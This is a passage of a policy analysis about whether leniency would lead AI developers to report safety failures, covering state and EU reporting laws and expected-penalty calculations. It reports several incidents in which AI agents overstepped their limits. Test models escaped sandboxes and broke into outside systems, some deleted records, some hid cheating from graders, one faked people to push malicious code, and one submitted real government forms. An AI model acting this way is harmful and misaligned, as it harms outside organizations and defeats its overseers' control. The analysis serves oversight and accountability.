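1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

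The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The report to the state needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and a statement of whether the company was using the model internally.

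The power-network finding fits none of the four categories, because nobody was harmed and the model did what its testers asked. The state may still hear of it through other reports. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The state could therefore learn of the capability months late, from a summary the developer wrote.

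Under SB 53, a large developer can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or safety practices, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own published safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

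These sums are tiny for the largest companies. If the state has a 20 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty for not reporting it is at most $200,000, which the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every five minutes.

### Confessing to a broken promise

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep any model that can attack a power network off computers with internet access. An engineer connects such a model to the internet for a weekend, and no harm results. The developer has violated SB 53 but does not have to report the violation, because a broken promise is not in itself a critical safety incident.

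This is the closest parallel to the scanner maker's bribe, since the violation is over and only the company knows about it. A promise of leniency could therefore apply, but SB 53 contains none. The attorney general could decide not to sue a company that reported itself, or could ask for a smaller penalty, but the act doesn't require either.

The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune. The allegation depended on OpenAI having made a specific promise. SB 53 limits this problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover and requiring companies to justify material changes within 30 days, but it leaves most of the details to the developer.

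### An attack that nobody had to report

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law arguably did not apply. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require harm that the attack did not cause. The fourth requires deception, and the models may simply have used every available means to solve their task. The test setting probably did not excuse OpenAI from reporting, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But the fourth category also requires the incident to show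 a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

They object that a developer has to answer these questions before it knows whether it must report, when reports are meant to help answer them. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They also suggest covering unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failed safeguards. Such a rule might well cover the power-network finding.

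After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

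### What the public can see

California's public records law does not cover incident reports or the summaries of internal risks. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on the incidents it has reviewed, but its reports will not identify the models (Johnson, 2025). Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

Confidentiality reduces the collateral consequences of reporting, but protects a developer less than NASA's system protects a pilot. The state can share a report with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 also does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that submitted it.

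The best-known enforcement action concerns the Hugging Face attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta first subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On November 16, 2026, he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit is probably not based on a failure to report, since the state's emergency office had found that no report was due. SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so a company can file every report on time and still be sued over the incident itself.

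### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed laws that closely follow California's. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July. Both laws use California's thresholds and its four kinds of incident. Neither was in force in early December 2026. The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

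| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
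| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The audits could matter more than the higher fines. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay an independent auditor to check whether they have substantially complied with the law, and must publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The auditor must describe every material deviation. If audits raised the chance of discovering a broken promise from 20 to 70 percent, the discount needed to make confessing worthwhile would fall from 80 to 30 percent, ignoring collateral costs.

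Federal action could still displace these laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation, days before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act (National Law Review). The order does not override state law by itself. A challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advised the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

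The states have also prepared for a federal reporting rule. All three laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the incident reports those laws require.

### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce those risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

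The duty to reduce risks lets European regulators punish a developer before anyone is hurt. The capability itself is still not an offense, but if the developer sells access to its power-network model in Europe without adequate safeguards, it may be breaking the law even if no customer ever misuses the model.

The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, sets out how to meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Because a cybersecurity breach can qualify without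 any injury, an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the European categories more easily than the American ones.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. At a 20 percent chance of detection, its expected fine for staying silent is at most $120 million, so a discount for self-reporting would be worth having.

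The AI Act already gives some companies credit for reporting themselves. Article 99(7) tells national authorities to consider how they learned of an infringement when they set a fine, and in particular whether the company notified them. But Article 99 covers fines that member states impose, for example on the maker of illegal hiring software. Only the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules on such models, and it does so under Article 101, whose shorter list of factors does not include self-reporting. The listed factors are the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate, and any commitments the developer has made, including under the Code of Practice.

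The Commission could perhaps treat a confession as a reason why a smaller fine is proportionate, but a developer would have no way to estimate the reduction. The Commission's first cartel program had the same weakness and attracted few reports.

### Employees who know

An authority may also learn of a violation from someone inside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response, and inform their directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company need not share it with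 that director.

A whistleblower who sues for retaliation has to show only that her report contributed to how the company treated her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

But covered employees are only those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place for reports of legal violations. An engineer who works on data centers and learns about the power-network test may have no protection if she reports it, because the company has broken no law.

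Illinois protects the same narrow group. New York dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the state's general labor law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. So an engineer outside the safety team may be better protected in New York than in California. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

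None of the three state laws pays employees for their information. Even if California offered 30 percent of the penalty, as the SEC can, an employee could collect at most $300,000 per violation.

### What federal prosecutors would credit

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements for advanced AI. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. In September the White House released an Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to keep rigorous internal controls so that their systems work as planned, and to detect and fix problems quickly (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The accord is also voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself an offense.

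On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memorandum how to judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memorandum calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use that name. Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct* that the definition is broad enough to include much ordinary business software.

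The memorandum creates no new legal duties. Under its first principle, using AI does not change what prosecutors have to prove, and unexpected behavior by a system does not by itself make the company criminally liable. A company also cannot escape liability by having an AI system carry out a crime. Prosecutors have to look for responsible people who took part with the state of mind the offense requires, such as knowledge or, for some offenses, willful blindness.

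This limits what a declination could offer an AI developer. Since the *New York Central* case, federal courts have attributed the crimes of employees to their employer, but a model is not an employee. If a model attacks a power company during a test and nobody at the developer intended or knowingly allowed it, prosecutors will usually have no employee's crime to attribute to the company. They could have a case if a manager saw the attack and let it continue, or if executives lied to investors about the test. Blanche also reminds prosecutors of the False Claims Act, which could apply if a developer knowingly misled the government about the safety of a model it was selling.

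If a company's compliance program finds a problem in time for the company to fix it and report itself, prosecutors can treat this as strong evidence that the program was working. That could persuade them not to bring charges, or to accept a milder settlement. The memorandum does not set a fixed discount for early detection.

Prosecutors will also ask whether the company's records show what people told the system to do and what it did. If the company chose not to keep prompts or outputs, prosecutors will consider whether that was reasonable given the risks. This scrutiny partly counters the temptation Arlen described to avoid creating evidence. A developer without logs may look careless, although under most statutes weak controls do not by themselves prove a guilty state of mind.

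### Reports that earn no credit

A developer's duty to report a critical safety incident can affect whether it gets credit for disclosing a related crime. Suppose a manager lets the attack on the power company continue, and a patient dies when a hospital loses electricity. The developer must report the incident to California within 15 days. That duty could disqualify its disclosure of the crime from credit under the Justice Department's older instructions to prosecutors, but not under the March 2026 policy as Davis Polk reads it.

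A report to a state agency alone generally earns no credit from federal prosecutors, so the developer has to tell the Justice Department as well. If it tells California first, state officials may forward the report to federal prosecutors before the developer contacts them, and its disclosure might then count only as a "near miss". The safest course is to report to both on the same day, even though the developer may not yet know whether anyone committed a crime. From January 2027, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois will leave it even less time to find out.

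If the developer has only the test result to report, it has nothing to gain from either system, because the Justice Department has no charge to decline and California has no fine to reduce. In Europe, if the model is already on the market, the report might show that the model's safeguards were inadequate and expose the company to a fine, with no stated reduction for coming forward.

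## What have AI developers disclosed without a promise of leniency?

American authorities offer AI developers nothing in return for reporting a dangerous test result, but developers still disclosed several serious failures in 2026. In most of these cases, someone outside the company already knew about the failure or was likely to find out.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached internal data and login credentials. The company disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

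On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test and run it in an environment with no direct internet access, but the models found a way onto the internet.

OpenAI spoke one day after it connected its models to the attack, but it had missed earlier warnings. A technical report that OpenAI published later gives this sequence:

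- May 26: By this date, models in training had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed at about the same time.
- June 27: A security alert led staff to a hacking test in which AI agents were passing messages to one another. They decided that the test could continue.
- July 5: Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down and resumed its hacking tests two days later.
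- July 11–13: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- July 17: OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.
- July 19–20: Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

By July 20, then, OpenAI had little chance of keeping the secret, so its quick announcement is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew. Extreme Networks' report, which came days before a newspaper article, is similarly weak evidence.

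OpenAI's first announcement left out the warnings from May, June and early July. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts at other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. Fortune (2026) contrasts this seven-point update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published at about the same time, and describes heavy pressure on OpenAI to say more. OpenAI eventually published a technical report with much more detail, in which it conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also gave outside researchers access, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has published a brief investigation of the agents' behavior.

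No law clearly required OpenAI to announce any of this, as Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI argued in July. The public did not know then whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's technical report later disclosed that they had sometimes tried to conceal their cheating from the automated graders, though there was little sign that they had tried to fool human reviewers. This strengthens the case that the models used deception, but the state laws also require a materially higher catastrophic risk, which remains in doubt.

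After the breach, OpenAI accepted slower research while it tightened security, and on July 25 it stopped training the model that had done most of the hacking. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two days after OpenAI announced the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the incident as an example and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. California subpoenaed OpenAI and later sued it.

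Most of these consequences came from the attack itself, and OpenAI would probably have faced them even if Hugging Face had identified it first. Disclosure may also have earned OpenAI some goodwill. On the day of the announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). However, Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

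### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its records of 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found six runs in which models broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic disclosed this publicly on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

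The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them online. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's disclosure is a much better test of candor than the Hugging Face breach, because Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer. The attacks might still have been discovered, since the victims had their own records and OpenAI's announcement had given every company a reason to look for such attacks. Anthropic may also have expected less blame as the second company to confess. Nolan (2026) introduced the news in Fortune as the second such disclosure by a major AI company that month.

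State law probably did not require this report either, since the break-ins injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. But disclosure carried a risk, because Anthropic had to tell organizations that its models had broken into their systems, which may have alerted them to legal claims they would otherwise never have known about.

Anthropic's first account made the failures look milder than its second. In July, it described them as mainly operational because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after rerunning parts of the test with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved. Stronger hints that the targets were real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

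The September account also reported that one model had deleted a victim's records and that the first search had missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic blamed this partly on its wish to disclose quickly. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Meta later disclosed that a testing error had also connected one of its models to the internet, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases. A developer that does not monitor its tests will find few failures to disclose, just as the scanner maker found its bribe only because someone read the expense claims.

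### A failure in a government test

In the next case, the developers could not have kept the failure secret, because it was found by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test and stopped the test within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

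The institute also admitted its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not monitored the test live, and had worded some instructions in a way that made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. Anthropic emphasized these conditions in its first response, saying AISI had removed safeguards and set no specific limits on how the models could use the internet (CNN (2026)).

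California's law would probably not have required a report of this incident, even though it involved sustained deception. The law covers models that deceive their own developer, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to deceive a stranger.

AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis on October 23. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed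 about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized they were being tested. The public can weigh the two explanations only because AISI had its own records and did not have to rely on Anthropic's.

A developer can avoid this kind of discovery by not submitting a model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without sending it to AISI, the first time it had done so. The release came after the July incident, but the timing does not show that the incident was the reason.

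### What Anthropic's risk report left out

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. In it, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks because of it (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). This is the clearest example of a developer disclosing something it could have kept secret, because outsiders could hardly have found the failure.

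The same report disclosed less about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The published version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two. According to that version, the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.9.

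The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Because METR accepted the conclusion about risk, this looks more like selective wording than a hidden danger. METR (2026) had already reviewed the equivalent part of the February report in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

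METR also made its own estimate after its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, without payment from the company, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

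Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions.

In October, Anthropic had redacted nothing from a METR review of another part of the same report, although it could have vetoed the whole review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it may have contained fewer trade secrets. This difference is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, but outsiders cannot check that explanation without seeing what the company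 removed.

### Allegations of silence

Two news stories raised the possibility that a developer had been slow to disclose a failure. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026)). The company may not have known about the access before the journalists did.

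The other story, about the Hugging Face breach, is a Washington Post report that OpenAI staff had failed for weeks to notice what their models had begun doing in the spring, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's own timeline is in one respect more damaging, because it shows that an internal team did see unauthorized internet access in May. OpenAI says that even in early July, its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI's delay in telling the public was eight weeks if counted from May 26, or one day if counted from July 20.

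Neither story establishes that a developer understood a serious failure and decided to hide it.

### Why disclose at all?

The timing of the disclosures suggests that the risk of discovery was a strong motive.

| Failure | Who else could have revealed it | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face and its investigators | Hugging Face announced the attack |
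| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | The victims, from their own records | OpenAI announced a similar failure |
| Models attack outsiders in the UK test | AISI | AISI found the attack itself |
| Gap in Anthropic's filters | Probably nobody | Anthropic was due to publish a regular risk report |

Even when no authority offers leniency, a developer can gain by disclosing a problem if exposure by someone else would cost it more. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million in business by disclosing, but $250 million if someone else exposed the problem, because customers would also conclude that the developer had hidden it. The developer can then expect to lose less by disclosing if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent. For OpenAI on July 20, that chance was close to 100 percent. If the chance is only 5 percent, as it might be for a gap in a filter, disclosing is the better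 choice only if it costs less than $12.5 million.

Anthropic may have expected disclosing the filter gap to do it less harm than that, or even to improve its reputation. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reviews the August report and praises the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. The writer, who had doubted the value of such reports, came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. A company that promises safety can gain from admitting a modest failure, but this gives it much less reason to admit one that would make customers leave.

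Both companies seem to have had customers in mind. OpenAI stressed that the Hugging Face breach had not affected its customers' data, and Anthropic stressed that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins.

Securities law may have mattered too, at least for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company doing so can be liable for misleading investors. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism, the lawyers' caution or newer forecasts may have influenced the filing.

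These motives explain why developers disclosed some failures, but not how many failures remain secret. If one developer has four serious failures in a year and reports them all, and another has ten and reports only the four that outsiders would have found anyway, the public sees four reports from each. A developer that has reported no break-ins may have had none, may never have searched its records, or may have found some and kept quiet.

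Someone with access to a company's internal records could start to tell these cases apart. For its investigation of the four break-ins, METR has an agreement with Anthropic that lets it read test records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement covers only Anthropic and initially runs for eight weeks.

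## Would leniency bring AI developers forward, and on what terms?

The fines in the new state laws are so small that even full immunity would rarely persuade an AI developer to confess. A company that broke the law alone gains from confessing under full immunity only if its collateral cost, C, is less than pF/(1 − p), where p is the chance of detection and F is the fine. Suppose a developer has broken a promise in its safety framework, faces California's maximum fine of $1 million, and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. Confessing would then save it money only if C were below about $430,000, and legal fees alone might exceed that.

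The European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover changes the result. For the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, F is $600 million and C can be as high as $257 million. For the one with $60 billion, F is $1.8 billion and C can be as high as $771 million.

These values of p and C are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often authorities discover a broken safety promise, and C depends on who sues and which customers leave. The table shows how the limit on C changes with p.

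| Chance of detection (p) | Largest C at which immunity works, $1 million fine | Largest C at which immunity works, $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $53,000 | $32 million |
| 30% | $430,000 | $257 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $600 million |
| 80% | $4 million | $2.4 billion |

The formula also uses the same C whether the company confesses or gets caught, although customers may punish a cover-up more harshly. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million in business by disclosing a problem and $250 million if someone else exposed it. If the fine is $1 million and the state offers no leniency, reporting costs less than staying silent when p is above 40.2 percent. Full immunity lowers that threshold to 39.8 percent, so California's pardon would matter only to a company whose estimate of p fell between the two.

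With a $600 million fine, a developer is better off reporting itself if its chance of being caught is above 82 percent without immunity, or above 12 percent with it. Immunity would therefore matter to almost any developer unsure of its chances. If the European Commission would in practice impose only $60 million, immunity would matter only to developers whose chance of being caught is between 32 and 52 percent. But the Commission has published no discount for developers that report themselves.

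### What leniency can offer for each kind of report

Leniency is easiest to offer when the developer has breached a legal duty. If an engineer connects a restricted model to the internet in violation of the company's published framework, California's attorney general can promise the company a smaller fine, or none, for reporting it, much as the Justice Department does for the scanner maker's bribe. This policy would probably need no new statute, because the attorney general already decides whether to sue. It would bind only the attorney general, so a shareholder or customer could still sue over the same incident.

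A safety failure may not break any law. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had applied for US visas. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department did not process any of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. Nobody was hurt, so state law probably did not require a report, and there was no obvious fine to waive.

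For a failure like this, an authority can make promises only about the report, such as keeping it confidential and not using it as evidence. These promises won't make a company report sooner if it hasn't noticed the problem. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay of roughly two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped more than leniency.

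A dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a power network, is neither an offense nor an accident, so leniency gives a developer no reason to report it. The developer may still fear that the government could delay the model's release or restrict who can buy it. The government can instead offer to keep the report secret, help with further tests, and set a deadline for its own review, so that the developer knows how long a report might delay the release.

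Some developers have promised to share such findings without any of this. By July 2025 Anthropic had committed to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but it was unclear how they were using the agreement, according to the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025).

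### Would developers race to confess?

Many outsiders may know about a developer's failure. Suppose a model has broken into another company during a test, and there is a 30 percent chance that the victim traces the attack, a 20 percent chance that an outside evaluator reports it, a 10 percent chance that an employee does and a 5 percent chance that a cloud provider does. If these chances are independent, the attack has a 48 percent chance of staying secret, so p, the chance that it comes out, is 52 percent. With a $600 million fine, immunity would then make disclosure worthwhile as long as C is below about $650 million. If only the employees know, p is 10 percent and C would have to be below about $67 million.

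Leniency breaks up cartels because each member faces punishment and only one can escape it, so members race to report first. A developer also has reason to hurry if it loses credit once the authority hears from someone else, such as the victim of a hack. But the developer has no rival for leniency, because the victim has done nothing wrong and does not need immunity.

Two organizations that each expect the other to disclose an incident may both do so even without a reward. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Both organizations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes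 the disclosures to each organization's certainty that the other would publish, but concedes that both also had reputational reasons to be open.

Disclosure can also spread between developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other firms quickly found incidents of their own after the Hugging Face breach. One announcement makes everyone look harder, which raises p across the industry. If p rises from 10 to 50 percent, the largest C that immunity can overcome rises from $67 million to $600 million.

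A rule that gave immunity only to the first developer would waste this effect, because Anthropic and Meta would have had less to gain by coming forward second and third. A short amnesty open to every developer after such an announcement would work better. The SEC's amnesty for questionable payments in the 1970s drew more than 400 companies while investigations were already under way.

Some witnesses to AI incidents never report them to an authority. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the reader Justin Philip Flores recounts how a cloud firewall caught an escape by ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training. The team first suspected an ordinary security incident. It later described the escape in a long technical paper, which the media overlooked for months.

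Independent researchers who test AI models lack legal protection and a central place to report what they find, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Lawmakers could let evaluators report serious failures to an authority even if their contracts forbid it. Developers might respond by giving fewer evaluators access, so this would work best where the law also requires outside testing.

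### Would they stop testing?

A company may avoid looking for problems it would have to report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a one-in-five chance of showing that a new model can break into power networks. If it does, the developer has to report the result and delay the release, which costs $50 million. Testing therefore costs $12 million on average. If the developer skips the test and the model does have this ability, there is a 5 percent chance of a scandal that costs $300 million. Skipping the test therefore costs $3 million on average, which is $9 million less than testing.

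Leniency removes most of the developer's reason to avoid testing but adds little reason to test. If the government keeps the result secret and reviews it quickly, the cost of a report falls to $5 million. Testing then costs $3 million on average, the same as not testing. Even if reporting cost nothing, the developer would gain only $1 million by testing.

A duty to test is more powerful. If releasing an untested model carried a $100 million penalty and a 50 percent chance of detection, skipping the test would cost $53 million on average, so the developer would test even if a report still cost $50 million. But the duty needs minimum standards. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and nobody specifies what they must include, the company gains by doing them badly or not at all.

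Leniency can make the problem worse if it ignores how the company found the failure. A developer that never tests and finds a broken safeguard by chance would receive the same leniency as one that spent millions looking for it. The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy avoided this by reducing penalties more when a company found a violation through a systematic audit.

An AI authority could do the same. If the fine were $600 million, the chance of detection 30 percent and C $50 million, a developer would accept a reduced fine of up to $145 million. The authority could waive the whole fine for failures that developers find through systematic tests and cut it by 80 percent, to $120 million, for the rest. Developers would then report whether or not they had found the failure through such tests, and those that had would save an extra $120 million.

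### What researchers and companies have proposed

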